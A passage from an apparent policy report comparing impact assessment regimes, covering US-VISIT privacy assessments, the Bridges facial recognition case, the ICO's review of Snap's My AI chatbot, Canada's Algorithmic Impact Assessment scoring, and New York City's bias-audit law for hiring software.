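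Homeland Security produced good assessments of prominent programmes, but in the 2006 financial year it had no compliant assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one, compared with 16% across the government. Its privacy arrangements were also fragile. After Kelly resigned, her post was vacant for ten months, and her successor was less assertive.

The department abandoned the chips in 2007 because they could not show that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the assessment process contributed a lot to that decision, but they also credit Congress, the advisory committee and the public. Nobody had yet challenged a privacy assessment in court. Under NEPA, by contrast, Bamberger and Mulligan think judges and a White House council had made agencies comply more seriously after a patchy start.

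### Facial recognition in Cardiff

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times at large public events. Cameras scanned passing faces, and software compared them with a watchlist of several hundred people. If it found a possible match, an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person. The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces, and the overwhelming majority belonged to people of no interest to the police.

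Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who said the cameras had filmed him twice in Cardiff, sued with the support of the campaign group Liberty. He lost in 2019, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* that the force had used the system unlawfully, because its policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. One privacy assessment allowed the watchlist to include "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone. The force's later data protection assessment left this category out, so the two assessments were inconsistent about whom the force was looking for.

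The court ruled that the data protection assessment was also inadequate, because it wrongly assumed that the system respected the right to private life. But it rejected some other criticisms and accepted that the police had recognised how many passers-by they would scan. The ruling therefore does little to define how thorough an assessment must be. Unlike a villager who sues under NEPA, Bridges could argue that the facial recognition itself violated his rights, so his case didn't depend on finding a fault in the assessment.

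The court also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. The police had written an "initial" equality assessment in April 2017, which raised no concerns, and never wrote another. The vendor would not release full details of the faces it had used to train the software, because it considered them commercially sensitive.

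A police officer examined 290 alerts and reported no bias. Of the 188 alerts for men, 124 were false (66%), and of the 102 for women, 84 were false (82%). Many of the women's false alerts came from two watchlist faces with very common features. The court objected that these figures could not show whether the software was biased, because nobody knew how many men and women had walked past the cameras. If 50,000 of each had walked past, about 0.25% of the men and 0.17% of the women would have triggered a false alert, a higher rate for men. With 100,000 men and 20,000 women, the rates would have been 0.12% and 0.42%, much higher for women.

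The police could not supply the missing numbers because they deleted the data of everyone who did not match. The deletion protected people's privacy but made follow-up harder. The force could have tested the software separately, or had someone independent do it. The court found that a public authority had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the software was biased, but it did not find that the software was biased. The only remedy was a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, which both sides agreed was enough.

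### Snap's chatbot and the regulator

Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all its British users on 19 April. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK that May, according to *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator.

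Snap dated its first assessment of the chatbot three days before the launch. When the ICO asked in May to see the assessment, Snap declined, calling it a "live document", and the ICO had to issue a formal demand. The first four versions rated the risk to users aged 13 to 17 as high even after mitigation, and marked that risk as "accepted". Because of that rating, Snap should have consulted the ICO before the launch, but it did not.

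In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap had broken both articles. It proposed ordering the company to stop using British users' data for My AI until it had an adequate assessment. Snap replied that the rating was a recording error, that it had actually judged the remaining risk to be medium, and that nobody had noticed the mistake in later versions. In November it submitted a fifth version of the assessment, in which no high risk remained.

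The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) accepted Snap's explanation, which a senior executive had supported in a signed witness statement, even though Snap's account was somewhat inconsistent and the error had appeared in four successive documents. It also concluded that the fifth version met the legal requirements. This left no grounds for an order, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024.

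The regulator was judging the assessment, not the chatbot's safety. It expressly declined to endorse Snap's conclusions, including its view that people would probably be more cautious with My AI than with ordinary online search services. But the case did lead Snap to rewrite the notice that users see when they first open the chatbot, and to let parents switch My AI off for their teenagers. In a closing statement, the ICO (2024) called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" and promised to keep monitoring the chatbot.

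A privacy office helped shape US-VISIT, and Snap made these changes to My AI because of a regulator's investigation, not a lawsuit. The expectation that assessments change systems mainly where outsiders can sue is therefore too narrow. In both cases, someone outside the project team could demand answers and was willing to do so. A regulator or an independent privacy office may do some of what courts do under NEPA. The expectation did hold in one respect, since Snap wrote a much more detailed assessment once it faced an order.

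### Ordinary practice, as far as anyone can see it

Most assessments never reach a court or a regulator. In March and April 2025, Hansen, Runge and colleagues surveyed 29 people who carry out data protection assessments (*Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, 2026). They recruited largely through professional networks, so the respondents probably take the work more seriously than average. Each respondent also counts for about 3% of the total, so the percentages are rough.

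Full privacy assessments appear to follow screening far more often than full environmental statements do in the US, where they are rare. In the survey, 45% of respondents said that about a quarter of the activities they screened went on to a full assessment, and nearly all the others said half or more. Cost may partly explain the difference. Almost half of the respondents worked in teams of two to four people, and 90% used a text template, so a full privacy assessment probably costs far less than a full environmental statement. Deployers may therefore have less reason to avoid a full assessment than the expectation on screening implied.

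However, the survey could not count systems that nobody screened. The US figures show that agencies failed to assess some systems that the law clearly covered, but these figures are unreliable. The State Department reported assessments for 151% of its covered systems, yet published none for some of its most sensitive border programmes.

The evidence better supports the expectation about scoping. Only 17% of survey respondents included representatives of the people affected in their teams. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), based on interviews with 26 professionals in 17 countries, also reports a perceived neglect of those people's interests. Some interviewees discussed building the EU's new fundamental rights assessments on top of data protection ones, which could extend this neglect to assessments under AI law. They also worried about "assessment fatigue".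 In the survey, 59% named lack of time among their biggest problems, and 79% named the complexity of the data use.

Snap's fifth assessment is a partial exception, because it covered indirect effects on teenagers. Snap considered whether they might rely on the chatbot for emotional support and become isolated, and described controls to stop them using it to do their homework. It had worked through all 15 principles of the ICO's code on designing services for children. As with the World Bank's rules on resettlement, detailed requirements seem to have directed attention to specific harms. But Snap wrote this version only after the regulator had threatened to act.

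In the first four versions of its privacy assessment, Snap gave one-word risk ratings without explaining them. In the fifth, it explained its reasoning, but it still lowered its rating from high to low for the risk that teenagers would not understand how the chatbot used their data, because of its own safeguards. The environmental reports that Singh's team studied reclassified harms in the same way. Nobody can tell how common this is in privacy assessments, because only 7% of the survey's respondents said their organisations published the results, though another 41% said theirs shared them with outside parties on request.

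The same secrecy makes it hard to judge the duty to consult a regulator. Hansen and colleagues do not report how often organisations consulted one, and a low number could mean either that few serious risks remained or that organisations rated their own safeguards generously. An outsider would need to read the assessments to find out which.

The evidence on follow-up is mixed. In the survey, 55% of respondents said they reviewed their assessments at least once a year, 59% said they did so when the activity changed, and 7% said they never did. Many environmental forecasts get less attention than that, but a review need not compare any forecast with what happened, and ratings such as "probable" or "significant" are too vague to check later. In the British cases, the closest thing to a checkable prediction was a requirement that false alerts not exceed one in 1,000, which appeared in the police's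 operating rules rather than their assessment. The rules set no separate limit for women or ethnic minorities, and the police had deleted the data needed to check one.

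## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments must publish their assessments of automated decision systems, whereas few organisations publish their privacy assessments. This duty dates from April 2019 and is the longest-running AI impact assessment requirement. It comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a binding instruction to officials rather than an Act of Parliament. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for departments, maintains the directive and the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the questionnaire that departments must complete.

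### Which systems need an assessment

A system needs an assessment only if it meets all five conditions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

- A federal department uses it. About 97 institutions count as departments.
- The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
- It helps to make an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.
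- It replaces or assists human judgement.
- It is in use on real cases, even if only in a pilot.

The directive's coverage does not depend on the technology a system uses. It can cover a simple set of rules that officials wrote from experience, but it does not cover an advanced language model that only drafts internal documents. If the welfare agency from the earlier example were a Canadian federal department, its software would need an assessment even though caseworkers make the final decision, because a score that an officer sees counts as part of the decision.

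The original wording was less clear. It covered systems that "recommend or make" a decision, and some departments concluded that lesser forms of help did not count. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, officials at the Secretariat, reported this in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, written in about 2022 as a basis for consultation. They also pointed out that the directive did not protect the government's own staff, after press reports that automated tools had shortlisted candidates for executive posts. The Secretariat then widened the scope, and software that screens résumés for federal jobs now needs an assessment.

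Some large users of automation are exempt from the rules. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its founding law, and the armed forces are exempt because they do not count as a department, although the defence ministry does. National security systems are exempt too, but the Secretariat asks departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can. Research and testing are exempt as long as the results do not affect real people.

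Departments apply these conditions themselves, and may consult their own lawyers if it is unclear whether a decision is administrative. The body that wants to proceed therefore also does the screening, which is the feature that made US environmental screening vulnerable.

### From answers to a score

The questionnaire has grown a good deal. An early version had about 57 questions and took 35 minutes, according to an archived page, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. By May 2026 there were 106. Answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score, and answers to the mitigation questions add up to a separate mitigation score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives these maximums:

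| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** |

The system's share of the 169 risk points determines its impact level. Level I (little to no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) covers 26–50%, Level III (high) covers 51–75%, and Level IV (very high) covers anything above 75%.

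Good mitigation can reduce the score. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the formula takes 15% off the raw score. Suppose the welfare agency's software gets 98 risk points:

- The raw score is 98 ÷ 169, or 58%, which is Level III.
- To qualify for the reduction, the agency needs 80% of 77 mitigation points. That is 61.6, so it needs 62.
- With 62 points, the score becomes 98 × 0.85, or 83.3. As a share of 169, that is 49.3%, which is Level II.

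The software has dropped a level because of the agency's own answers. With 61 mitigation points, its score would have stayed at 58%. The reduction can change the level of any system with a raw score of 26–29%, 51–58% or 76–88%.

The Secretariat states that carrying out the measures required at a given level does not lower that level; only a new assessment can change it. But departments are supposed to complete the questionnaire twice anyway, at the start of the design phase and just before launch, and they publish the second set of answers as final. A department could therefore start at Level III, add safeguards and launch at Level II. That is reasonable if the safeguards work. But a department gets credit under the formula for having a safeguard without having to show beforehand how much harm it prevents, a weakness shared by the US "mitigated" finding.

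A department could qualify without consulting anyone. Consultations account for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and the other 67 make up 87% of the total, which is above the threshold.

A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot describe, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. If a department's software would score 88 points (52%) with full information, but the department cannot answer questions worth 4 of those points, the software scores 84 (49.7%) and is placed in Level II instead of Level III. A department that has bought software from a secretive vendor may well have several such gaps.

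The weights also make the level an imperfect guide to harm. The data questions carry more points than the impact questions. A system with no data risk could score at most 114 of 169 points, or 67%, so it could never reach Level IV, however grave its decisions. A system with no points for impact could score 69% and land in Level III. Real systems are unlikely to be at either extreme, but a messy database can add as many points as a serious effect on someone's life. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, warns that scores from tools like this one can create new risks if people make errors or misread them.

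### What the level changes

A higher level brings heavier duties. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* included these:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice that a system is involved | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As for Level III |
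| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Explanation | General, published | Given to each person refused | As for Level II | As for Level II |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The drop from 58% to 49.3% would move the housing system from Level III to Level II. At Level III a caseworker has to make the final decision. At Level II the software could refuse an application by itself, and the agency could switch it on without its own head's approval. A drop from Level IV to Level III would remove the second reviewer and the need for approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Only that approval requires the consent of someone outside the department, as a quarry requires the consent of a public authority.

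The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed requiring departments to give notice even at Level I, and requiring the senior official in charge of the programme to approve systems at Levels I and II. The Secretariat updated the directive in summer 2025, as the advertising trade body IAB Canada reported at the time in its *Policy Summer Reading List*. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting US guidance on AI risk to Canadian rules.

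### How many assessments departments have published

Departments publish their results on the Open Government Portal. Veterans Affairs, for example, assessed a system that supports decisions on disability benefits. The portal held one assessment early on, five at the time of the third review, 18 in spring 2024 and 22 that August.

Bitar and colleagues suggested several reasons for the slow start. The directive did not apply to systems from before April 2020, the pandemic had taken up departments' time, and many institutions may not have known about the rule or understood which systems it covered. The officials expected the number to rise as more projects came within the rule, and it did. But they also cited an earlier government count of more than 300 AI projects, at various stages of development, in the 2019–20 financial year, and 22 assessments by 2024 looks low by comparison.

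In November 2025 the government published its first federal AI Register, which makes a closer comparison possible. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems on it, from 42 organisations. Dividing 22 by 409 gives about 5%, and it would be easy to conclude that departments had ignored the directive for the other 95%. That would be wrong, for several reasons:

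- Only 39% of the systems, or about 160, were in production. Another 44% were still in development, and a department does not have to publish an assessment until just before launch.
- Many of the others are office tools, such as chatbots for staff, transcription services and legal search engines. They make no decision about anyone's rights.
- Some belong to exempt bodies. The register includes the Canada Revenue Agency's tool for detecting fraudulent transactions, for example.
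- The two counts are 15 months apart.
- The directive also covers simple rule-based systems that a department might not think of as AI, so some assessed systems may not be on the register at all.

Das and colleagues report that departments use 86% of the registered systems internally. That figure can't serve as an estimate of the share outside the directive either, because an internal tool may still affect the public. For example, one system on the register highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire temporary foreign workers. The scope guide's examples of what the directive covers include summarising a client's information for an officer deciding eligibility. Another system, at the border agency, flags "pre-determined areas of concern" in security screening. It might be covered, or it might fall under the national security exemption.

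The compliance rate is therefore unknown, but someone could estimate it by identifying which of the roughly 160 systems in production help to make administrative decisions and looking for each of those on the portal. Until then, the Canadian numbers only weakly support the expectation that deployers will keep most systems out of full assessment. The questionnaire is also much cheaper to complete than a US environmental impact statement, so a department has less to gain by avoiding it. Departments are probably more tempted to answer it in a way that gives their system a lower impact level.

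The evidence on timing is better. Bitar and colleagues found that departments had published some of the assessments only after the system was already in use. The directive did not then specify when to publish, and the officials worried that a department could wait until well into a system's life to do so. The Secretariat fixed this in the 2023 text, which required publication before launch. However, publishing before launch does not guarantee an early assessment. A department can fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, months after choosing its vendor.

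### What the questions cover

The questionnaire covers more subjects than the expectation on scoping implied. Its impact section asks about rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests and the environment, as well as how long an effect would last and whether it would be reversible. The same questions apply to every department, so a department cannot leave out an awkward subject the way the consultants in Uganda largely did.

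The Secretariat has also added risk questions, going from 51 in 2024 to 65 by May 2026. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed asking whether people would suffer from *not* being subject to the system, how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone, and whether any variable might stand in for a protected characteristic such as race. The last question could prompt the welfare agency to notice that a missing address is a proxy for something else. The current impact section asks how well the system performs for people with a range of personal characteristics, so at least some of the proposals seem to have been adopted.

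However, a department can answer a question about an effect without studying the effect. For the proposed question about people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, a department would choose between "little to no", "moderate", "high" and "very high" impact. It could choose "moderate" without estimating how many families would lose support. Under the test set out in the Uganda case, that answer would not count as covering the effect.

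The assessment is most likely to miss the system's effect on caseworkers. Bitar and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to treat a computer's output as objective, and acknowledge that it can undermine the human decision that the directive requires at Levels III and IV. In 2024 the Secretariat proposed that departments record every time an official overrides the system, along with complaints and unexpected effects, and use the records to correct problems. These records would help a lot in detecting automation bias. If the agency's caseworkers overruled only 3 of 10,000 scores, managers would have good reason to ask whether they were still reading the files.

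Das and colleagues found a similar gap in the register. Its entries describe what each tool can do and how much time it should save, but rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the results or recognise mistakes. Some entries call a system a pilot or an experiment, which at least signals uncertainty, while others mention no limitations. The researchers conclude that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" rather than as decisions that people can contest. They studied only the register's text, so their findings do not show that departments neglect training, which the directive requires separately. The register also has no field for most of what they found missing, and officials seldom add information beyond the fields on a form.

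### Who checks the answers

The official responsible for the programme that will use the system is also responsible for the assessment, so the proponent writes it, as in most environmental assessment regimes. At Levels II to IV, the department must then get a peer review from experts, who may come from another government body, a university, a campaign group or a private company.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* leaves most of the arrangements to the department, which chooses the reviewers, may pay them, supplies the documents they read and judges whether they have a conflict of interest. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict, recommends choosing experts from outside the department and warns against reciprocal reviews, in which two departments approve each other's work. These precautions are sensible, but they still rely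 on the department to apply them to itself.

Reviewers first compare the questionnaire answers with the documents to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. Because this check comes before launch, it can still affect the system under review, unlike the British quality mark for environmental consultancies. But reviewers cannot stop the launch, and they do not have to reproduce the department's test results. Their report goes to the official who runs the programme, who may reject its recommendations. The Secretariat encourages the department to publish its response but does not require it.

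Level I systems get no peer review, so if the welfare agency wrongly scores its software at 24%, no reviewer will look at the answers that produced the score. An agency can also avoid review of a system with a raw score of 28% by earning 62 mitigation points, which lower the score to 23.8%. The Environmental Protection Agency's check on US environmental reviews has the same limit.

When Bitar and colleagues wrote, departments also did not have to publish peer reviews or complete them by a set date. The researchers called this a missed opportunity, because the public had only the project team's own description of its system. Departments must now publish the full review before launch, or a plain-language summary if security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full publication.

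Most assessments were expected to find the risks low or manageable and to give reasoning that outsiders could not check. The Canadian design makes it easy for departments to rate risks as low or manageable. A low level alone would be little evidence that a department had understated the risks, since many benefit and permit systems really are minor. But a researcher could check whether unusually many published scores fall just below the cutoffs between levels, at 25%, 50% and 75%. That would suggest that departments were adjusting their answers to stay in the lower level.

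The Canadian assessment does better on the second part than most of the environmental reports Singh's team examined. The questions, weights and thresholds are public, so anyone can redo the arithmetic, and the tool's results page shows why a system received its level. But an outsider usually can't tell whether the answers are true, because the department keeps the evidence and has to produce it only on request.

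### After launch

The expectation about follow-up only partly fits the Canadian rules, which require more follow-up than many environmental laws do. Departments must monitor results, review and update their assessments on a schedule, and publish information on how effective and efficient each system is. The questionnaire also asks how they expect the system to perform against its targets. If the welfare agency gave a target for errors among applicants with no fixed address, anyone could later check whether the agency had met it.

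But the agency does not have to choose that target. It could promise to cut waiting times from six weeks to two, measure them, and report that it had met its target without finding out how many families it had wrongly refused. The agency also sets its own review schedule. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for Level III and IV systems and for those that affect many people, but sets no minimum.

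By the time of the third review, the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone for breaking the directive, although the possible consequences range from extra training to financial penalties for individuals. Lack of time may be part of the reason. The directive originally called for a review of its own text every six months, but the amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to finish. Bitar and colleagues complained that the small team was almost always reviewing the rules, which left it less able to help departments follow them. The Secretariat has since moved to a review every two years.

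In its fourth review, the Secretariat aimed to increase and verify compliance. It proposed that a senior official in each department sign a summary of how a system meets the directive and submit it before launch, and that the Secretariat publish an annual overview. The May 2026 guidance refers to two reporting duties where the 2023 text had one, so the Secretariat has probably adopted at least the signed summary. The summary should make it harder for a department to overlook the directive altogether, but it is still self-reporting, which proved a weak check on developers in British Columbia.

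Outsiders have little power to make a department change a system. If a system helped a department refuse someone, that person can challenge the refusal, and the department must tell them how, but the directive gives them no procedure for challenging the assessment. No one outside the department has to approve a system below Level IV. If the pattern from the environmental and privacy cases holds, few departments will have redesigned or dropped a system because of the questionnaire. The third and fourth reviews do not show whether this has happened, because both concentrate on the wording of the rules and neither measures whether decisions improved.

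Immigration lawyers have nevertheless used the published assessments in their work. Visa applicants have few other ways to learn how software handled their files. Under the 2023 text, the department did not have to tell applicants that software was involved if the system was rated Level I. A lawyer who finds the assessment on the portal at least knows which system to ask about, and can compare the department's answers with what happened to her client.

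## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

A bias audit is much narrower than an impact assessment. It compares how hiring software treats applicants of each sex and race, but does not cover other harms, alternatives to the software or mitigation. New York City's audit rule is still a useful test because, unlike the Canadian directive, it binds private companies, and because researchers and state auditors have checked how companies and the city apply it.

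The city enacted the rule, Local Law 144, in late 2021. It put the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which mainly deals with dishonest businesses and unpaid wages, in charge of writing the details and enforcing them. The department delayed the start twice, and the law took effect in July 2023.

### What employers must do

Suppose a bank in Manhattan rents software that scores applications for cashier jobs. The law covers the software only if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the department's rules, the bank must do one of three things for the software to qualify:

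- rely on the score alone
- give the score more weight than any other criterion
- use the score to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, for example by a recruiter.

If the score counts for 40% of the bank's decision, experience for 30% and an interview for 30%, the law covers the software. The law stops applying if the bank changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35% and never lets the score overrule anyone, even though the same software still scores every applicant. Canada's directive is harder to avoid, because any score that an official sees counts as part of the decision.

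If the law applies, the bank must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results on its website. The auditor must not have a financial stake in the bank or in the outcome. The bank must also tell applicants that it uses the software and what the software assesses. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the bank doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for instance because an applicant has a disability.

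Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the first study of compliance, puts the maximum at $547,500 a year, which is 365 days at the top rate. It adds that the law doesn't specify whether each system, applicant or job advertisement is a separate violation. Rejected applicants have no right to sue under the law.

The law lets the bank keep using the software however badly it scores in the audit. It relies on publicity, on the theory that applicants will avoid employers with poor audit results, so employers will want fairer software.

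### Working out an impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software passes 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. For software that gives scores, like the bank's, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median in place of the selection rate.

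Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no threshold.

The calculation leaves out applicants whose sex or race the employer does not know. If another 25 women in the example had applied without giving their sex, the calculation would not count them.

- If the software rejected all 25, it passed 40 of 125 women, or 32%, and the true ratio is 0.64.
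- If it passed all 25, it passed 65 of 125 women, or 52%. Women are then the most selected group, so their true ratio is 1, and the men's is 0.5 ÷ 0.52, or 0.96.

Both cases are extreme, but missing data are common. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more applicants than they included. For audits that disclosed the number missing, the researchers calculated the same kind of extreme range and found that the ratio could have been below 0.8 in 70% of cases. That share was 28% under the milder assumption that the missing applicants came from each group in the same proportions as the others.

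### How many employers posted an audit

In autumn 2023, Wright's team asked 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites as if they were looking for a job, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Across 391 employers, the team found 18 audits (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). Eleven employers had posted both. The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. It also included 124 employers with no openings in New York at the time. Among the other 267, 14 had posted an audit (5%), about the same share as in the full sample.

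The students found no audit for 95% of the employers, but those employers didn't necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover how it uses it. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the audit where the students didn't find it. It may also have seen the results and kept them private, which would be a breach. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

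The missing notices are even harder to interpret, because employers may send the notice by email or post after someone applies, and the students did not apply.

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its software was not covered.

Employers have a strong reason to reach that view. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which could cost the employer far more than the city's fine. In the audits that Wright's team collected, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. The software may have treated groups that evenly, but employers with worse ratios may also have chosen not to publish them.

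These results fit the expectation that deployers who screen their own systems will keep most of them out of full assessment, but they don't confirm it, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used software that the law covers. The wording of the test is stronger evidence than the count, because two employers with identical software can correctly reach opposite answers.

One employer told the researchers that it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York, to comply with the law. This suggests that the law had some effect, which counts a little against the expectation that assessments change systems mainly where outsiders can sue. However, the employer was responding to the legal duty itself, not to anything an audit had found.

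### What the paid auditors produced

Gerchick of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and her colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, published in 44 reports. Eleven firms did the audits, and three of them produced more than half of the reports. The employer or the software vendor hires the auditor, just as a quarry company hires its own consultants for an environmental impact assessment.

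In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the much lower figure from Wright's team, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%. Paid auditors do publish unfavorable results, whereas people paid to write environmental reports rarely find significant harm. The most likely reason is that the city prescribes the formula, so auditors can't describe a low ratio as "not significant after mitigation".

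Auditors have more freedom in choosing the data. They may use test data if an employer has too few real applicants for a meaningful result, and 16% of the reports did so. In some of these audits, a random number generator produced the scores, so the ratios did not measure how the software treats anyone. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

Three-quarters of the reports used data from real hiring, but even these may not describe the employer that posted them, because auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same software. If a bank passes only applicants who score above 90 and the other employers pass everyone above 60, the pooled ratio is a poor guide to the bank's own ratio. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer whose website they were on.

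One auditor gave the software a "pass" on various standards, even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed any software on any standard.

The law gives auditors a fixed formula instead of letting them choose which harms to study, so their work can't show whether people writing a broader AI impact assessment would overlook indirect effects. Auditors also don't have to propose safeguards or judge whether a harm is acceptable, which is where environmental reports tended to favour the developer. The audits leave out age, disability and pregnancy because the law doesn't require them to cover these. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that found industry lobbying had shaped the law's choice of categories.

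A yearly audit of real hiring decisions could be better follow-up than most environmental forecasts get. But the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had also posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier one, so nobody could check whether the software had become fairer unless someone had saved a copy.

### Two complaints in two years

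The department waited for applicants to complain. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its approach as "education-first" and said it had not received a significant number of complaints.

That December the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years that called enforcement ineffective. The department had received only two complaints about hiring software in that time, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026).

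An applicant has little chance to complain, because she may never learn that software scored her. The notice is supposed to tell her, but an employer that considers itself exempt won't send one. An applicant who did suspect something would have had trouble reaching the right office. The state auditors made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that callers often ended up at other agencies, and that one was told to complain to the employer she was accusing. The department's website also lacked clear instructions for these complaints.

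The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt write that these concerned the quality and independence of the bias audits, the data and methods, and the public posting. Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same totals.

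The 32 companies came from Cornell and ACLU lists of employers that had already posted an audit, so the possible violations were among companies that had at least tried to comply. The comparison did not cover employers that had posted no audit, where the more serious breaches would be. It also does not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because one company can have several problems and the auditors called all of them potential.

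The department had better procedures available when it reviewed the 32 companies, but it did not use its formal workbook for investigations or consult the city's technology office. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the department could have asked the bank how much weight it gave the score.

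The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions, proper tracking of complaints, more technical advice, and interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate. But it declined to find out why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to look for violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate those the state auditors had identified. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak reason, because a department that relies on complaints and receives one a year would have none even if most employers were breaking the law.

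### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since become more aggressive in general. Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner at the start of 2026, after the city had replied to the Comptroller. In May he told the Council that the department was authorized to employ 561 people, its highest number ever, but had only 409 on staff (Levine 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). He listed cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchises, a used-car dealer and others, but none about hiring software.

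By the autumn, AI was higher on his agenda. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that his strategy emphasised enforcing existing city laws. In November, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), from another law firm, WilmerHale, advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use and to prepare a response before the department contacts them. The department also has a new research and analytics division that could help it with technical reviews, which it handled badly before.

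A New York City Council bill introduced in May would create an office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement, according to Hoodline. The Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

A portal would fix the misdirected calls, but it would not help an applicant who doesn't know that software scored her. To find employers that have wrongly exempted themselves, the department would have to ask companies that have posted nothing to show how they use their software. If the bank says the score counts for only 30%, an investigator could check that against a sample of its hiring decisions.

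## Colorado and the US federal government: how durable the legal duty is

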